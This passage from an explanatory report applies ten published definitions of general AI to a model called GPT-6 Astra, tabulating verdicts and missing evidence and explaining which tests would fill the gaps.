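7. Add tasks that need reframing or a new concept. For reframing, testers can mix in ordinary problems, as Fascendini and colleagues did with their riddles. For concepts, they can compare a system that keeps its tools from earlier tasks with a copy that starts with none.

Few of these steps require new science. Most of the money would go toward paying enough people to take the tests and running tasks that last for weeks.

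### The procedure applied to GPT-6 Astra

Astra is a better example than its November successor because outsiders have published more about it. The verdicts below use the evidence available in early December 2026. "Unproven" means a test is possible but nobody has published an adequate one.

| Meaning of "general" | Verdict on GPT-6 Astra | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High reward across all computable environments (Legg and Hutter) | Unknown | A named reference machine and results on a sample of environments |
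| Broad, strong performance like a person's (Chen and co-authors) | Met | Ordinary tasks that last for days or weeks |
| All ten abilities of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Unproven | The ten scores, especially for memory between sessions |
| Better than half of skilled adults at most tasks (Morris and colleagues) | Unproven | An agreed list of tasks, with results from skilled people |
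| Better than people at most valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Probably not met | Results from many occupations, and a decision on physical work |
| Eight of ten difficult tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Unproven | A ruling by the judges |
| A high position on the factor that benchmarks share | Met at its release | Results on unusual tasks that no developer had trained for |
| Learning new skills as efficiently as people (ARC Prize) | Met for short games, with memory preserved | Its training on similar games, and skills that take people months |
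| Reframing problems across domains | Unproven | Unfamiliar problems that give no hint that reframing is needed |
| Forming reusable concepts | Unproven | Tools or ideas from one task that help with a different one |

The judgment on paid work is based mainly on Epoch's staff tasks, where Astra fell short of the standard for employees. Those tasks come from only one workplace, but the charter requires a system to outperform people at most valuable work, and Astra has shown nothing close to that. Chen and his co-authors set the most lenient standard in the table, and models weaker than Astra had already met it.

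The second and fourth rows look alike but get different verdicts because Morris and colleagues compare a system task by task with people who have the relevant skill, while Chen and colleagues ask only for the kind of breadth and depth that individual people have.

Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. A few graders could work out Astra's ten ability scores in weeks, and the experiment with saved tools needs only existing games and more computing time. Memory is the slowest to test, because finding out whether a system can learn a job over three months takes three months, and OpenAI replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after about two months.
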